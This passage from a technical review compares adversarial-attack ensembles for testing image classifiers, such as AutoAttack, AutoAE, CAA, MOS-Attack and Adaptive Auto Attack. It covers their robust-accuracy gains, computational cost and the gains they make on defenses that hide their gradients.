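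The standard remedy is to compare the greedy set with the best single item and keep the better of the two. *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β* (Baliga, Xie and Byju, 2026) proves that this guarantees about 42.9% of the best possible value, and that no higher guarantee is possible for the method. The guarantee drops to 35.8% if the search stops at the first item that exceeds the remaining budget, as AutoAE does, instead of skipping it and continuing. In the paper's worst case, the greedy rule picks many small items that each duplicate a little of the value of two large ones, until neither large item fits in the budget. For attacks, the remedy is to compare the ensemble with the strongest single attack, which AutoAE does not do.

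All these guarantees are too loose to settle whether combining attacks helps, so greedy ensembles have to be judged by experiment. If AutoAttack's robust accuracy of 44.04% on the Madry model were the lowest that any ensemble could reach, an ensemble could satisfy the 63% guarantee and still leave 59.9%, whereas APGD-T alone leaves 44.28%. Liu and colleagues also prove that, with an unlimited budget, AutoAE needs at most four times the minimum expected number of steps to break every image. If some images are truly robust, that minimum is infinite, and so is the bound.

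### What AutoAE gains

AutoAE chose from five attacks for ℓ∞: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the DLR loss, FAB, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the multi-target attack that CAA also uses. The ℓ2 pool added DDN. Each attack could run once, with one of eight step counts, and the whole ensemble could use at most 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues ran the search on 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and one adversarially trained model for each distance. They used older models, ranked 49th and 14th on their leaderboards, to test whether the ensembles would transfer to stronger defenses.

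AutoAE's search took seven rounds for ℓ∞ and five for ℓ2. When an attack appeared twice, AutoAE kept only the longer run, which left four attacks in the ℓ∞ ensemble and three in the ℓ2 ensemble. Both ensembles include the two APGD attacks and the multi-target attack, so their members differ mainly in their losses and targets.

Liu and colleagues applied the two ensembles unchanged to 45 defenses from the top of the RobustBench leaderboards. The leaderboards also record the lowest robust accuracy achieved by any valid attack on each defense. AutoAE lowered this figure for 29 defenses. The table gives AutoAE's gains over AutoAttack in points.

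| Setting | Defenses | Range of gains | Median gain | Improved on best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 20 | 0.01 to 0.46 | 0.055 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 15 | 0 to 3.28 | 0 | 4 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 5 | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0.03 | 5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 5 | 0.18 to 1.44 | 0.36 | 5 |

AutoAE beat AutoAttack on all 20 CIFAR-10 defenses under ℓ∞, so its advantage is unlikely to be chance, but it is small. On 17 of the 20 defenses, it was less than 0.1 points, or fewer than ten images in 10,000. Of the 29 improvements on the best known figure, 22 were below 0.1 points. Under ℓ2, AutoAE and AutoAttack left the same robust accuracy on 11 of 15 defenses.

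AutoAE also did slightly better than CAA, although CAA ran a separate search for each defense and AutoAE did not. Of the 13 defenses with results for both, AutoAE was ahead by 0.01 to 0.09 points on nine, level on three and behind on one.

Liu and colleagues do not explain the remaining improvements, which are large enough to need an explanation. The largest is on an ℓ2 model by Rice and colleagues, where robust accuracy fell from 67.68% under AutoAttack to 64.40% under AutoAE's ℓ2 ensemble. That ensemble consists of three gradient attacks closely related to AutoAttack's first two, and it gained at most 0.10 points on the other 14 defenses. One of the three attacks may happen to suit this model, in which case that attack alone would produce most of the gain. The gain could also come from a difference in setup between the leaderboard's run and Liu and colleagues' run. The paper does not report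 scores for each attack, which would help to decide between these explanations.

On ImageNet, the largest gain, 1.44 points, is on a model by Wong and colleagues. Scionis and colleagues independently tested what appears to be the same model on 1,000 images, and their largest ℓ∞ ensemble beat AutoAttack by 0.5 points. It did not beat AutoAttack on any of their other nine ImageNet models under ℓ∞. AutoAttack may therefore miss more adversarial examples on this model than it usually does.

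Liu and colleagues also ran the search directly on the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 defense under ℓ∞, by Rebuffi and colleagues, and report that the resulting ensemble reduced robust accuracy to 46.3%, about 20 points below the 66.53% under their general ensemble. An error in the 46.3% figure seems more likely than a 20-point gain that nobody else has found. The tailored ensemble contains the multi-target attack, APGD with cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner and FAB. The first two are also in the general ensemble, so the other two attacks, or different step counts, would have to account for almost the whole drop. *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) later tested what appears, from its architecture and score, to be the same model. It ran APGD with eight losses and five restarts each, and all 40 runs together left a robust accuracy of 66.68%.

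Liu and colleagues do not report AutoAE's precise gain over its strongest member. They compare the ensemble with individual attacks only in a plot for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, where the ensemble has the lowest robust accuracy. On the sixteen defenses that Croce and Hein's re-evaluation left roughly unchanged, AutoAttack beat APGD-T, a strong single attack, by a median of 0.02 points, and AutoAE's median gain over AutoAttack is 0.055 points. The two sets of models differ, but together the figures suggest that AutoAE beats APGD-T by around a tenth of a point on typical CIFAR-10 models.

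The gains were larger when the attacker could not use the target model's gradients. Liu and colleagues generated altered images on one of three CIFAR-10 defenses and tried them on another. In all six pairings, accuracy was 1.06 to 1.58 points lower on AutoAE's images than on AutoAttack's. This is a different test, because an image that barely crosses the first model's decision boundary succeeds there but may fail on the second. How each ensemble chooses among several successful versions of an image can therefore affect its score, even if both ensembles fool the first model on the same original images.

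### Approaching the attack frontier

AutoAE picks its attacks for one fixed budget ε. Scionis and colleagues instead build ensembles intended to work at every budget. Their attacks search for the smallest change that causes an error, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every ε. Plotted against ε, robust accuracy falls from the model's ordinary accuracy to zero.

They run their whole pool of attacks, including restarts and targeted runs, and take the smallest distance that any run found for each image. The curve for these distances is the attack frontier. A smaller ensemble can match the frontier but cannot get below it, because the frontier already includes every member's result. The attack optimality index measures how close it comes:

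index = (R₀ · ε_min − area under the ensemble's curve) / (R₀ · ε_min − area under the frontier)

Here R₀ is the accuracy on unaltered images and ε_min is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The product R₀ · ε_min is the area under the curve if no attack succeeded below ε_min. If R₀ is 0.9 and ε_min is 10, this area is 9. If the area under the frontier is 4.0 and the area under the ensemble's curve is 4.1, the index is (9 − 4.1)/(9 − 4.0) = 4.9/5.0, or 98%.

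The search applies the greedy rule to the average index on 17 models. At each step it can start a new run or extend an existing one, up to 1,000 queries per run. Scionis and colleagues record the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, so each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones. They call the procedure heuristic and claim no guarantee for it. Its rules are also more complicated than those in the theorems above, because extending a run uses only the additional queries and the search can add a restart only after it has added the basic attack.

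Returns diminished as the ensembles grew. On the 13 models left out of the search, the average index under ℓ2 rose from 98.83% to 99.36% with 4,000 more queries, and to 99.56% with another 4,000. Under ℓ∞ it rose from 99.29% at 4,000 queries to 99.57% at 12,000.

At the standard budgets, the ensembles with 12,000 queries beat AutoAttack on the 13 models by an average of 1.5 points under ℓ2 and 0.6 under ℓ1, but lost by 0.2 points under ℓ∞. The ℓ2 result looks like a much larger gain from combining attacks than AutoAE achieved.

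But none of the 13 models was trained to resist ℓ2 attacks. Twelve had adversarial training under ℓ∞ and one under ℓ0, which limits how many pixels an attacker may change. Four of the 17 models used in the search had ℓ2 training. On three of these, the ensemble left the same ℓ2 robust accuracy as AutoAttack, and on the fourth it was weaker by 0.1 points, or one image in 1,000. Because the search had used these four models, any bias in the comparison should have favoured the ensemble.

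The table groups the models by the distance used in training and includes models used in the search and models left out of it. It gives the average gain in points over AutoAttack at 12,000 queries, with the range in brackets.

| Trained to resist | Models | Attacked under ℓ∞ | Attacked under ℓ2 | Attacked under ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 22 | −0.11 (−0.9 to 0.5) | 1.37 (0 to 4.8) | 0.45 (−0.6 to 2.5) |
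| ℓ2 | 4 | −0.15 (−0.5 to 0.1) | −0.03 (−0.1 to 0) | 0.08 (−0.9 to 1.8) |

The average gain is zero or slightly negative when the attack uses the distance the model was trained for. The ℓ2 gains come entirely from models trained under ℓ∞. The ℓ2 ensemble tied with AutoAttack on the other four models, which were trained under ℓ0, ℓ1, or a mixture of three distances.

The ℓ1 results are a partial exception. The ensemble gained 0.3 points on the only model trained purely for ℓ1, and 1.0 point on the one trained for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together. AutoAttack may be further from the best achievable result under ℓ1, even on models trained for ℓ1, but two models are too few to be sure.

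A sample of 1,000 images could be too small to show a gain of a tenth of a percentage point, but Liu and colleagues' ℓ2 results make such a gain unlikely. Their 15 ℓ2 defenses include models from the same four sources as the four ℓ2-trained models here. On all of these, AutoAE broke at most one more image in 10,000 than AutoAttack. The two searches used different pools and selection rules, and both performed about as well as AutoAttack. On models trained for the ℓ2 distance, a better combination of gradient attacks seems to have almost no room to improve on these results.

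The gain on the 13 models is also uneven. Three ImageNet models, all trained under ℓ∞, account for almost two thirds of it, with gains of 3.9, 4.2 and 4.8 points. Without them, the average falls from 1.5 to 0.7 points. These three models have about 53% robust accuracy under ℓ∞, but only 20% to 32% under ℓ2 when attacked with AutoAttack. The gains show that AutoAttack had overestimated their ℓ2 robustness, but are poor evidence about models facing the attacks they were trained to resist.

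It is also unclear how much of the ℓ2 gain comes from combining attacks. Alma and PDGD, two attacks that AutoAttack does not contain, use 9,100 of the 12,000 queries, including their restarts and targeted runs. Both search for the smallest successful change by balancing its size against the need to cause an error. On the three ImageNet models, the ensemble was already 2.5 to 3.5 points ahead of AutoAttack at 4,000 queries. Scionis and colleagues report robust accuracy only for whole ensembles, so one strong ℓ2 attack might account for most of the difference. The natural control would be to run Alma and PDGD separately, each with the full 12,000 queries.

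An ensemble can have a high optimality index and still miss many errors, because the frontier depends on the pool. If all the attacks in the pool miss the same images, the index is still close to 100%. The pool used by Scionis and colleagues contains only gradient attacks and has no counterpart to Square, so, as they note, it does not reliably test defenses that hide their gradients.

The index can also be high when an ensemble does worse than AutoAttack at the standard budget. On one ImageNet model, the ℓ∞ ensemble had an index of 99.37%, but at 4/255 it left 33.1% robust accuracy, compared with 32.2% for AutoAttack. The index averages over the whole curve, so a gap of nearly a point at one budget hardly affects it.

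### Optimising several losses in one attack

MOS-Attack optimises several losses together in a single run instead of pooling separate runs. Guo and colleagues chose eight, among them cross-entropy, the margin between two classes' scores, DLR and four losses that earlier researchers had found by automated search. The attack works on K altered copies z₁, …, z_K of the same image and tries to maximise

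minᵢ maxₖ Lᵢ(zₖ)

The attack takes the highest value of each loss Lᵢ among the K copies, then tries to raise the lowest of these eight values. With K = 1, a single altered image has to score high on all eight losses, while a larger K lets different images score high on different losses. Guo and colleagues replace the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations so that APGD can follow the gradient for 50 steps.

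Guo and colleagues tested the attack on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet models under ℓ∞. With five copies, it lowered robust accuracy by 1.85 to 3.78 points more than APGD with cross-entropy and five restarts. But on every model, the strongest of the eight losses was one of the four found by automated search, not cross-entropy. They name that loss for each model but don't give its score, so the gain over the strongest component is unknown.

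A fairer baseline in the paper is an ensemble of eight separate APGD runs, one for each loss. MOS-Attack ranged from 0.03 points worse than this ensemble to 0.10 points better on CIFAR-10, and from 0.20 worse to 0.14 better on ImageNet. Using five restarts per loss instead of one run lowered the ensemble's robust accuracy figures on the CIFAR-10 models by 0.14 to 0.37 points. Restarts therefore helped more than joint optimisation on these models, but took five times as many runs.

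MOS-Attack's main results do not include AutoAttack, but many of the same models appear in Liu and colleagues' table, which does. Six of the CIFAR-10 models can be matched by source and score. MOS-Attack was weaker than AutoAttack on all six, leaving robust accuracy 0.10 to 0.32 points higher. It was also weaker on all five ImageNet models, by 0.10 to 0.86 points, although the two groups may have used different samples of 5,000 images. MOS-Attack is therefore not evidence that a combination of losses can beat the standard ensemble.

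The experiments suggest that pooling more losses gains so little because raising one loss usually raises the others. Attacks that use different losses therefore often break the same images. Guo and colleagues examined the altered images that contributed most to the objective and found that 61.3% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on ImageNet had high values on all eight losses. Even with a single copy, MOS-Attack came within 0.4 points of the eight separate runs on every CIFAR-10 model.

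The choice of losses matters more than their number. On three CIFAR-10 models and one ImageNet model, a version with three of the automatically found losses did about as well as the version with eight. A version with cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR was weaker, leaving 1.8 to 2.6 points more robust accuracy than the version with three automatically found losses. With a single copy, it was also 0.20 to 0.26 points worse on all four models than one run of APGD on cross-entropy alone. An ensemble of the same three losses could not have done worse than its own cross-entropy run. Joint optimisation lacks that guarantee because the other losses can steer the search away from an error that cross-entropy alone would have found.

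## The same robust accuracy at lower cost

On most well-defended models, composed attacks beat AutoAttack by only about a tenth of a point, but several run much faster. Mao and colleagues claim that CAA is six times faster than AutoAttack. Most of the speedup comes from leaving out FAB-T and Square, which account for about four fifths of AutoAttack's computation and add almost nothing on ordinary robust models.

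### Steps, gradients, queries and seconds

Depending on the paper, the forward and backward pass of a single APGD step count as one step, one gradient evaluation or two queries. Other attacks need different numbers of passes, so there is no fixed conversion between these units. Square needs one forward pass per try and no gradients. FAB-T seems to need three passes per step, judging by the query counts Melis and colleagues measured. The table shows how much computation AutoAttack uses on an image it never breaks.

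| Attack | Steps or tries | Gradient evaluations | Forward and backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| APGD-T | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| FAB-T | 900 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Square | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| AutoAttack | 6,900 | 1,900 | 9,700 |

Mao and colleagues report 4,850 gradient evaluations for AutoAttack, over two and a half times the 1,900 in the table. They do not show their calculation, but 4,850 and their figure for FAB, 1,350, are exactly half of 9,700 and 2,700, so they apparently counted any two passes as one gradient evaluation. CAA's 800 evaluations then correspond to 1,600 passes, and the claimed sixfold reduction holds for passes. Actual gradient evaluations fall only from 1,900 to 800, a factor of 2.4.

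*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* gives 4,900 steps for AutoAttack, also without a breakdown. That is probably the same count, rounded up.

Running time also depends on the model and the hardware. In Melis and colleagues' experiments, APGD-CE and APGD-T together used about 1,260 queries per image on both PreActResNet-18 and XCiT-L12. With the same graphics processor (GPU) and the same 1,000 images, they took 139 seconds on PreActResNet-18 and 1,392 seconds on XCiT-L12. Queries that need only a forward pass, like Square's, also take less time. Square's queries were 9% to 26% faster than APGD-T's on the three models without gradient masking, so query counts slightly exaggerate the time an evaluator saves by leaving Square out.

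### What early dropping does to the cost

AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it has broken it, so the average number of passes per image is below 9,700. Melis and colleagues measured an average of 6,683 on a WideResNet-28-10. About 67.8% of the images survived all four attacks and so took the full 9,700 passes, which contributes about 6,580 to the average. The broken images account for the other 100 or so. The 6,683 and Mao and colleagues' 4,850 therefore describe the same attack, but the first is an average in single passes and the second appears to be a worst case in pairs of passes.

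Because of early dropping, AutoAttack needs more computation on more robust models, so the amount measured on one model is a poor guide to the amount needed on another. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on 5,000 ImageNet images, AutoAttack used about 160 passes per image on an undefended ResNet-50 and about 3,800 on an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2.

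Comparisons on the same robust model are safer, because both attacks use most of their compute on the images they fail to break. On such an image, APGD-CE and APGD-T together need 2,000 passes, or 21% of AutoAttack's 9,700. On the WideResNet-28-10, they averaged 1,440 queries, or 22% of AutoAttack's 6,683, and took 23% as long.

Early dropping might seem to be an advantage of combining attacks, since a cheap attack can clear away easy images before an expensive one starts. This saves computation only if

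c₁ < b · c₂

where c₁ is the cheap attack's average cost per image, b is the share of images it breaks, and c₂ is what the expensive attack would have spent on each of those images. On the WideResNet-28-10, APGD-CE cost 196 queries per image and broke at most 28.6% of the images. It therefore paid for itself only if APGD-T would have needed more than about 685 queries, or almost three and a half target classes, on the images that APGD-CE broke. Targeted attacks usually succeed within the first three classes, as the Minimum-Margin experiments below suggest, so APGD-CE probably saved nothing.

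### Leaving out FAB-T and Square

The two smaller ensembles from earlier sections save computation by running neither FAB-T nor Square. APGD-CE plus APGD-T matched AutoAttack on the WideResNet-28-10 with 1,440 queries instead of 6,683. PMA plus APGD-T did slightly better than AutoAttack on all 29 models tested and took about 25% of the time. Replacing APGD-CE with PMA improves the result a little, but both pairs need 2,000 passes on an image they fail to break.

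PMA alone needs only 200 passes. On one ImageNet model it took 718 seconds, about 3% of AutoAttack's 22,328 seconds, but robust accuracy is typically 0.1 points higher under PMA than under AutoAttack. The time saved matters most for very large tests, such as the one on a million web photographs, which would have taken AutoAttack an estimated several months.

### Adaptive Auto Attack

Adaptive Auto Attack, by Liu, Cheng and colleagues (a different group from Liu and colleagues, who built AutoAE), uses a single attack rather than a combination. It runs PGD on the margin loss with many restarts, and saves computation by choosing better starting points and stopping early on images that look too hard to attack.

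To find a starting point, the attack gives each class a weight and takes seven steps that increase the weighted sum of the class scores. A negative weight lowers a class's score, and a positive weight raises it. ODI-PGD, the attack with varied starting points that Mao and colleagues also tested, draws all the weights at random. Liu, Cheng and colleagues ran ODI-PGD on 11 defenses and found that, on most of them, the weights in successful attacks tended to be negative for the correct class and positive for the class that the model ended up choosing.

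Adaptive Auto Attack learns this pattern separately for each model:

1. In the first run, draw all weights at random.
2. Add up the weights from the successful attacks, class by class, and keep only the sign of each sum.
3. In later runs, draw the correct class's weight mostly from the side that its sign indicates. If the sign is negative, for example, the range is −0.5 to 0.1.
4. Choose one wrong class at random and give it a weight of 0.8 or −0.8, according to its sign. Draw the other weights at random.

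At each restart, the attack also skips the images with the lowest loss, where it is furthest from success. It skips 10% of the images at the first restart and 10 percentage points more at each later one until the share reaches 90%, then raises the share more slowly to 97%. Meanwhile, the runs lengthen from 25 steps to 50. Skipped images count as robust, so skipping can make the attack weaker but cannot make the measured robust accuracy too low.

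The table shows results for five of the models. Passes are totals for the whole test set, in millions.

| Model | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, Adaptive Auto Attack | Passes, AutoAttack | Passes, Adaptive Auto Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 65.88% | 65.78% | 64.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 with TRADES | 53.08% | 53.01% | 52.4 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 49.21% | 49.16% | 48.9 | 5.1 |
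| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 36.88% | 36.86% | 37.3 | 3.8 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 38.14% | 38.12% | 19.0 | 4.0 |

In the main experiments, Adaptive Auto Attack lowered robust accuracy further than AutoAttack on all 35 CIFAR-10 and all 12 CIFAR-100 models. The difference was 0.04 to 0.16 points on the 28 CIFAR-10 models with the highest robust accuracy and 0.02 to 0.15 points on the CIFAR-100 models. Liu, Cheng and colleagues report that it used on average 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes. The saving in forward passes is larger because Square accounts for most of AutoAttack's forward passes. On ImageNet the savings were about half as large.

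Most of the reduction in passes on the first model in the table comes from not running FAB-T and Square. Together, those two attacks use 7,700 passes on each of the 6,588 surviving images, or about 51 million of AutoAttack's 64 million passes. APGD-CE and APGD-T use the other 13 million or so, 4.8 times fewer than the whole ensemble. Adaptive Auto Attack's own techniques halve that number.

This model also appears in the PMA experiments, where the set of 17 attacks reduced its robust accuracy to 65.82%. Restarting one attack from well-chosen points did as well as pooling 17 attacks, with a small fraction of the computation. The difference of four images is too small to show that restarting did better, and this is only one model. But the result suggests that restarts could have achieved much of the 17-attack ensemble's gain over PMA.

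Each of the two techniques adds little, but the total gain over AutoAttack is also small. With 150 steps per image, learned starting directions lowered robust accuracy by 0.10 to 0.18 points more than random ones on seven ordinary models. Reversing the learned directions made the attack weaker than random starts on all seven. With 500 steps, skipping hard images lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.08 to 0.14 points on three models.

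Both techniques need several restarts to work. When *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* limited Adaptive Auto Attack and PMA to 100 steps, five ordinary CIFAR-10 models kept 0.5 to 1.4 points more robust accuracy against Adaptive Auto Attack than against PMA.

### The Minimum-Margin attack

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, save computation by trying fewer target classes. Their attack maximises

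z(t) − z(y)

for one wrong class t at a time, using APGD's rule for the step size. Unlike DLR, this loss does not rescale the scores. The attack ranks the wrong classes by the probability that the model gives them on the unaltered image, tries the highest first and stops as soon as one succeeds. The fastest version, MM3, tries at most three classes for 20 steps each.

Gao and colleagues report that MM3 performs comparably to AutoAttack in 3% of the time, but they compare it with a weaker version of AutoAttack that uses untargeted APGD and FAB. MM3 takes 2% of the time of the standard targeted version but is clearly less effective. The table compares the attacks on five CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 models that differ in their adversarial training. MM9 is assumed to take 20 steps per class, like MM3. A negative gap means the attack was stronger than standard AutoAttack.

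| Attack | Classes × steps | Passes on an unbroken image | Gap from AutoAttack in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM3 | 3 × 20 | 120 | 0.57 to 1.51 |
| MM9 | 9 × 20 | 360 | 0.07 to 0.10 |
| MM+ | 9 × 100 | 1,800 | −0.07 to 0.00 |

MM9 has the best trade-off between attack strength and compute, coming within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's robust accuracy with less than 4% of its passes. MM+ matches or slightly beats AutoAttack on all five models and uses the same amount of compute as APGD-T, so one targeted attack was enough to match AutoAttack on these models, too.

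Gao and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, targeting only the three highest-ranked classes achieved 99.13% of the successes of targeting all nine, with a third of the computation. When an attack breaks about 53% of the images, the missing 0.87% comes to nearly half a percentage point of robust accuracy. That is more than AutoAttack gained over APGD-T on any of the sixteen models whose original evaluations Croce and Hein had found roughly correct. The method saves more time on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, targeting three classes instead of 99 cut the time to 3% and kept 99.49% of the successes.

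### When a search pays for itself

CAA's reported cost leaves out the search, which took three GPU-days, or three days on one processor. The search tried about 420 sequences on 4,000 images. To estimate when it pays for itself, assume that:

- each candidate used 1,600 passes per image, like the sequence that won;
- neither the search nor later evaluations dropped broken images early;
- every later evaluation uses 10,000 images.

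The search then took 420 × 4,000 × 1,600, or about 2.7 billion passes. Each evaluation with CAA instead of AutoAttack saves (9,700 − 1,600) × 10,000, or 81 million passes. The search took 33.2 times that many, so the total savings exceed the passes used in the search by the 34th evaluation. If each evaluation uses only 1,000 images, this takes 332 or 333 evaluations.

At the speeds Melis and colleagues report, AutoAttack would take about 1.5 hours for 10,000 images on PreActResNet-18 and 6.8 hours on WideResNet-28-10. If CAA takes a sixth of that time and the search takes 72 hours for each model, the time saved would match the search time after about 57 evaluations of the smaller model and 13 of the larger one. The GPUs probably differ, so these are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

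The break-even point is much higher if the alternative to CAA is APGD-CE plus APGD-T. CAA then saves only 400 passes per image, so it takes 672 evaluations to offset the search. Compared with PMA alone, CAA saves no passes, so it never offsets the search. CAA may also need more passes than reported. If it pools every shorter version of its sequence, as the published paper describes, it needs 2,800 passes per image and is slower than APGD-CE plus APGD-T even without the search.

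Reusing the published sequence avoids the computation needed for a search. Running a new search for every model, as CAA_dic does, never saves computation, because by the same estimate each search takes as much as 28 runs of AutoAttack. The new sequences lowered robust accuracy by only 0.09 points on average compared with the reused one.

### How much of the saving comes from combining attacks

CAA saves 8,100 passes per unbroken image compared with AutoAttack. Dropping FAB-T and Square from AutoAttack would save 7,700, or 95%, without any search or chaining. CAA's design accounts for at most the remaining 400, some of which come from running fewer steps. Chaining alone can save some time, but the 15% it saved in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test is small compared with the fourfold to fivefold saving from dropping the two attacks.

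Replacing a weak component can also be a better use of computation than adding another one. Gao and colleagues ran a 20-step targeted attack on the same 10,000 images, once with the plain score difference and once with DLR. The plain version broke 5,219 images and the DLR version broke 5,078, including only two that the plain version missed. Switching from DLR to the plain difference broke 141 more images with no extra computation, while running both would nearly double the computation to break two more.

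## Gains on defenses that hide their gradients

On defenses that mask their gradients, adding one more attack can lower robust accuracy by ten points. Attacks also became unreliable, though less severely, on the Mixing model and on MMA, JEM and PCL, where CAA made its larger gains. But many of the largest gains come from choosing or adapting a single attack to suit the defense, and pooling several attacks then adds little.

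### Why masking makes attacks complementary

An ensemble can outperform its strongest attack only by breaking images that attack misses. Suppose 600 of 1,000 images are breakable. If the strongest attack breaks 590, the others can add at most 10 images, or one percentage point. If gradient masking cuts its total to 400, they can add up to 200. How many they add depends on why the strongest attack failed. Another attack that relies on the same useless gradients will miss many of the same images, but one that needs no gradients may break most of the images the strongest attack missed.

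*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defense can spoil its gradients. One is shattered gradients, which come from operations without a useful derivative, such as rounding every colour value to the nearest of 16 levels, 17 steps apart on the 0-to-255 scale. A tiny change to the image usually leaves the rounded version the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. A change of eight steps, however, moves nearly half of all values to a different level. Square makes changes of about that size and uses only the resulting scores, so rounding does not stop it.

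Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defense, such as a random rotation of each image before the model classifies it. An attack step that helps under one rotation may hurt under the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defense passes the image through a long chain of computations, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large along the way.

An attacker can often repair the gradient instead of doing without it. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the defense normally to get the scores, but puts a smooth substitute in place of the awkward step when computing the gradient. For rounding, the substitute can simply return the value unchanged, because rounding alters it so little. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) deals with randomness by averaging the gradient over m random draws of the defense's transformation t:

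(1/m) · Σᵢ ∇L( tᵢ(x), y )

Each step then follows a direction that works for most draws.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a major machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They adapted a gradient attack to each of the seven, which reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% on six and to 55% on the other.

### AutoAttack on a masked model

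The AutoAttack ablation by Melis and colleagues included a fourth model, a sparse ResNet-18 with k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) activation. k-WTA keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are the k largest, making the output jump. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2020) introduced these jumps deliberately in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, to make the gradient invalid at points spread densely over the possible inputs.

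| Attacks run | Attack success | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 64.3% | 35.7% |
| + APGD-T | 75.6% | 24.4% |
| + FAB-T | 75.6% | 24.4% |
| + Square | 86.5% | 13.5% |

Square, which added nothing on the three ordinary models, broke 109 of the 244 images that survived the other three attacks. FAB-T added nothing here; it works quite differently from APGD but also follows gradients. Turning random starts and gradient averaging on or off made little difference, and Square added between 9.6 and 10.9 points in all four setups.

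The ensemble's gain over its strongest member is unknown without separate scores for APGD-T and Square. It is at most 22.2 points, the gain over APGD-CE, and could be close to zero if Square alone would have broken nearly all the images the ensemble broke.

### Searching for an attack that suits the defense

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, instead search for a new ensemble for each defense. Their tool is called Adaptive AutoAttack, but it is unrelated to Liu, Cheng and colleagues' attack of almost the same name. The search chooses from three kinds of building block:

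- Eight attack algorithms: FGSM, PGD, APGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, FAB, Square and NES, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs. The search also sets options such as the number of steps, restarts and EOT draws.
- Five losses: cross-entropy, DLR, the margin between two classes' scores, the correct class's score alone, and a loss that pulls the scores towards those of a real image from another class. Most attacks can use any of these, with or without a target class.
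- Changes to the network: the search can remove any layer whose input and output have the same size, or use BPDA with one of three substitutes for a layer's derivative.

The attack uses the changed network only to produce altered images. An image counts as a success only if it fools the original model, so removing a layer cannot create false successes.

The search works as follows:

1. Run APGD-CE with each possible change to the network and keep the change that works best.
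2. Draw 100 images that the ensemble has not yet broken and try 64 attacks on them. A statistical model proposes the settings, based on how earlier attempts scored.
3. Test the best 16 attacks on 200 images and the best four of those on 400, then add the winner to the ensemble.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the ensemble has three attacks.

The search rejects attacks that exceed a time limit of 0.5 to 3 seconds per image, depending on the model. The result is an ensemble because every attack starts from the original image, though Yao and colleagues call it a sequence.

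### Adversarially trained models and other defenses

Yao and colleagues tested 24 CIFAR-10 defenses under the ℓ∞ distance. They added BPDA to AutoAttack for defenses with non-differentiable steps and used AutoAttack's randomised version for defenses with randomness. The gains below are therefore measured against a somewhat adapted AutoAttack.

Six of the defenses are adversarially trained models without another defense mechanism, five of them from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard. On these six, robust accuracy under the searched ensemble ranged from 0.09 points lower to 0.02 points higher than under AutoAttack, with a median of 0.025 points lower. These differences are smaller than the variation across three runs of the search, where results ranged from 0.42 points better than AutoAttack to 0.39 points worse. The searched ensembles ran faster than AutoAttack on all six models, but took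 longer when the search time is included.

The other 18 defenses use detectors, randomness, unusual activations or other mechanisms, sometimes combined with adversarial training. The median gain on these was 2.2 points, and the gain was at least three points on nine of them. The table gives robust accuracy for those nine. The perturbation budget is 4/255 for the input transformations, the Metzen detector and k-WTA on its own, and about 8/255 for the rest.

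| Defense | AutoAttack | Searched ensemble | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-calibrated training with a detector | 77.64% | 39.54% | 38.10 |
| Input transformations | 22.30% | 12.14% | 10.16 |
| JEM with JPEG compression and reverse sigmoid | 15.27% | 5.24% | 10.03 |
| JEM with random rotation | 22.29% | 13.45% | 8.84 |
| k-WTA | 19.82% | 11.11% | 8.71 |
| AWP with random rotation | 49.53% | 41.99% | 7.54 |
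| Detector by Hu and colleagues | 6.25% | 3.07% | 3.18 |
| Detector by Metzen and colleagues | 6.17% | 3.04% | 3.13 |
| k-WTA with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 3.09 |

For the three defenses with a detector, an altered image counts as a success only if the detector accepts it.

On the remaining nine defenses, the results ranged from a loss of 0.37 points to a gain of 1.35. Four of these defenses had less than 5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so a stronger attack could gain little.

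The JEM results show that added layers can give the searched ensemble a large advantage over AutoAttack. Without them, JEM's robust accuracy is 5.15% under AutoAttack and 5.16% under the searched ensemble. With JPEG compression and the reverse sigmoid, a layer that distorts the output scores to obstruct attackers, it rises to 15.27% under AutoAttack but only 5.24% under the searched ensemble, so the added layers made AutoAttack much weaker but hardly made the classifier more robust.

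### Composing attacks or adapting one

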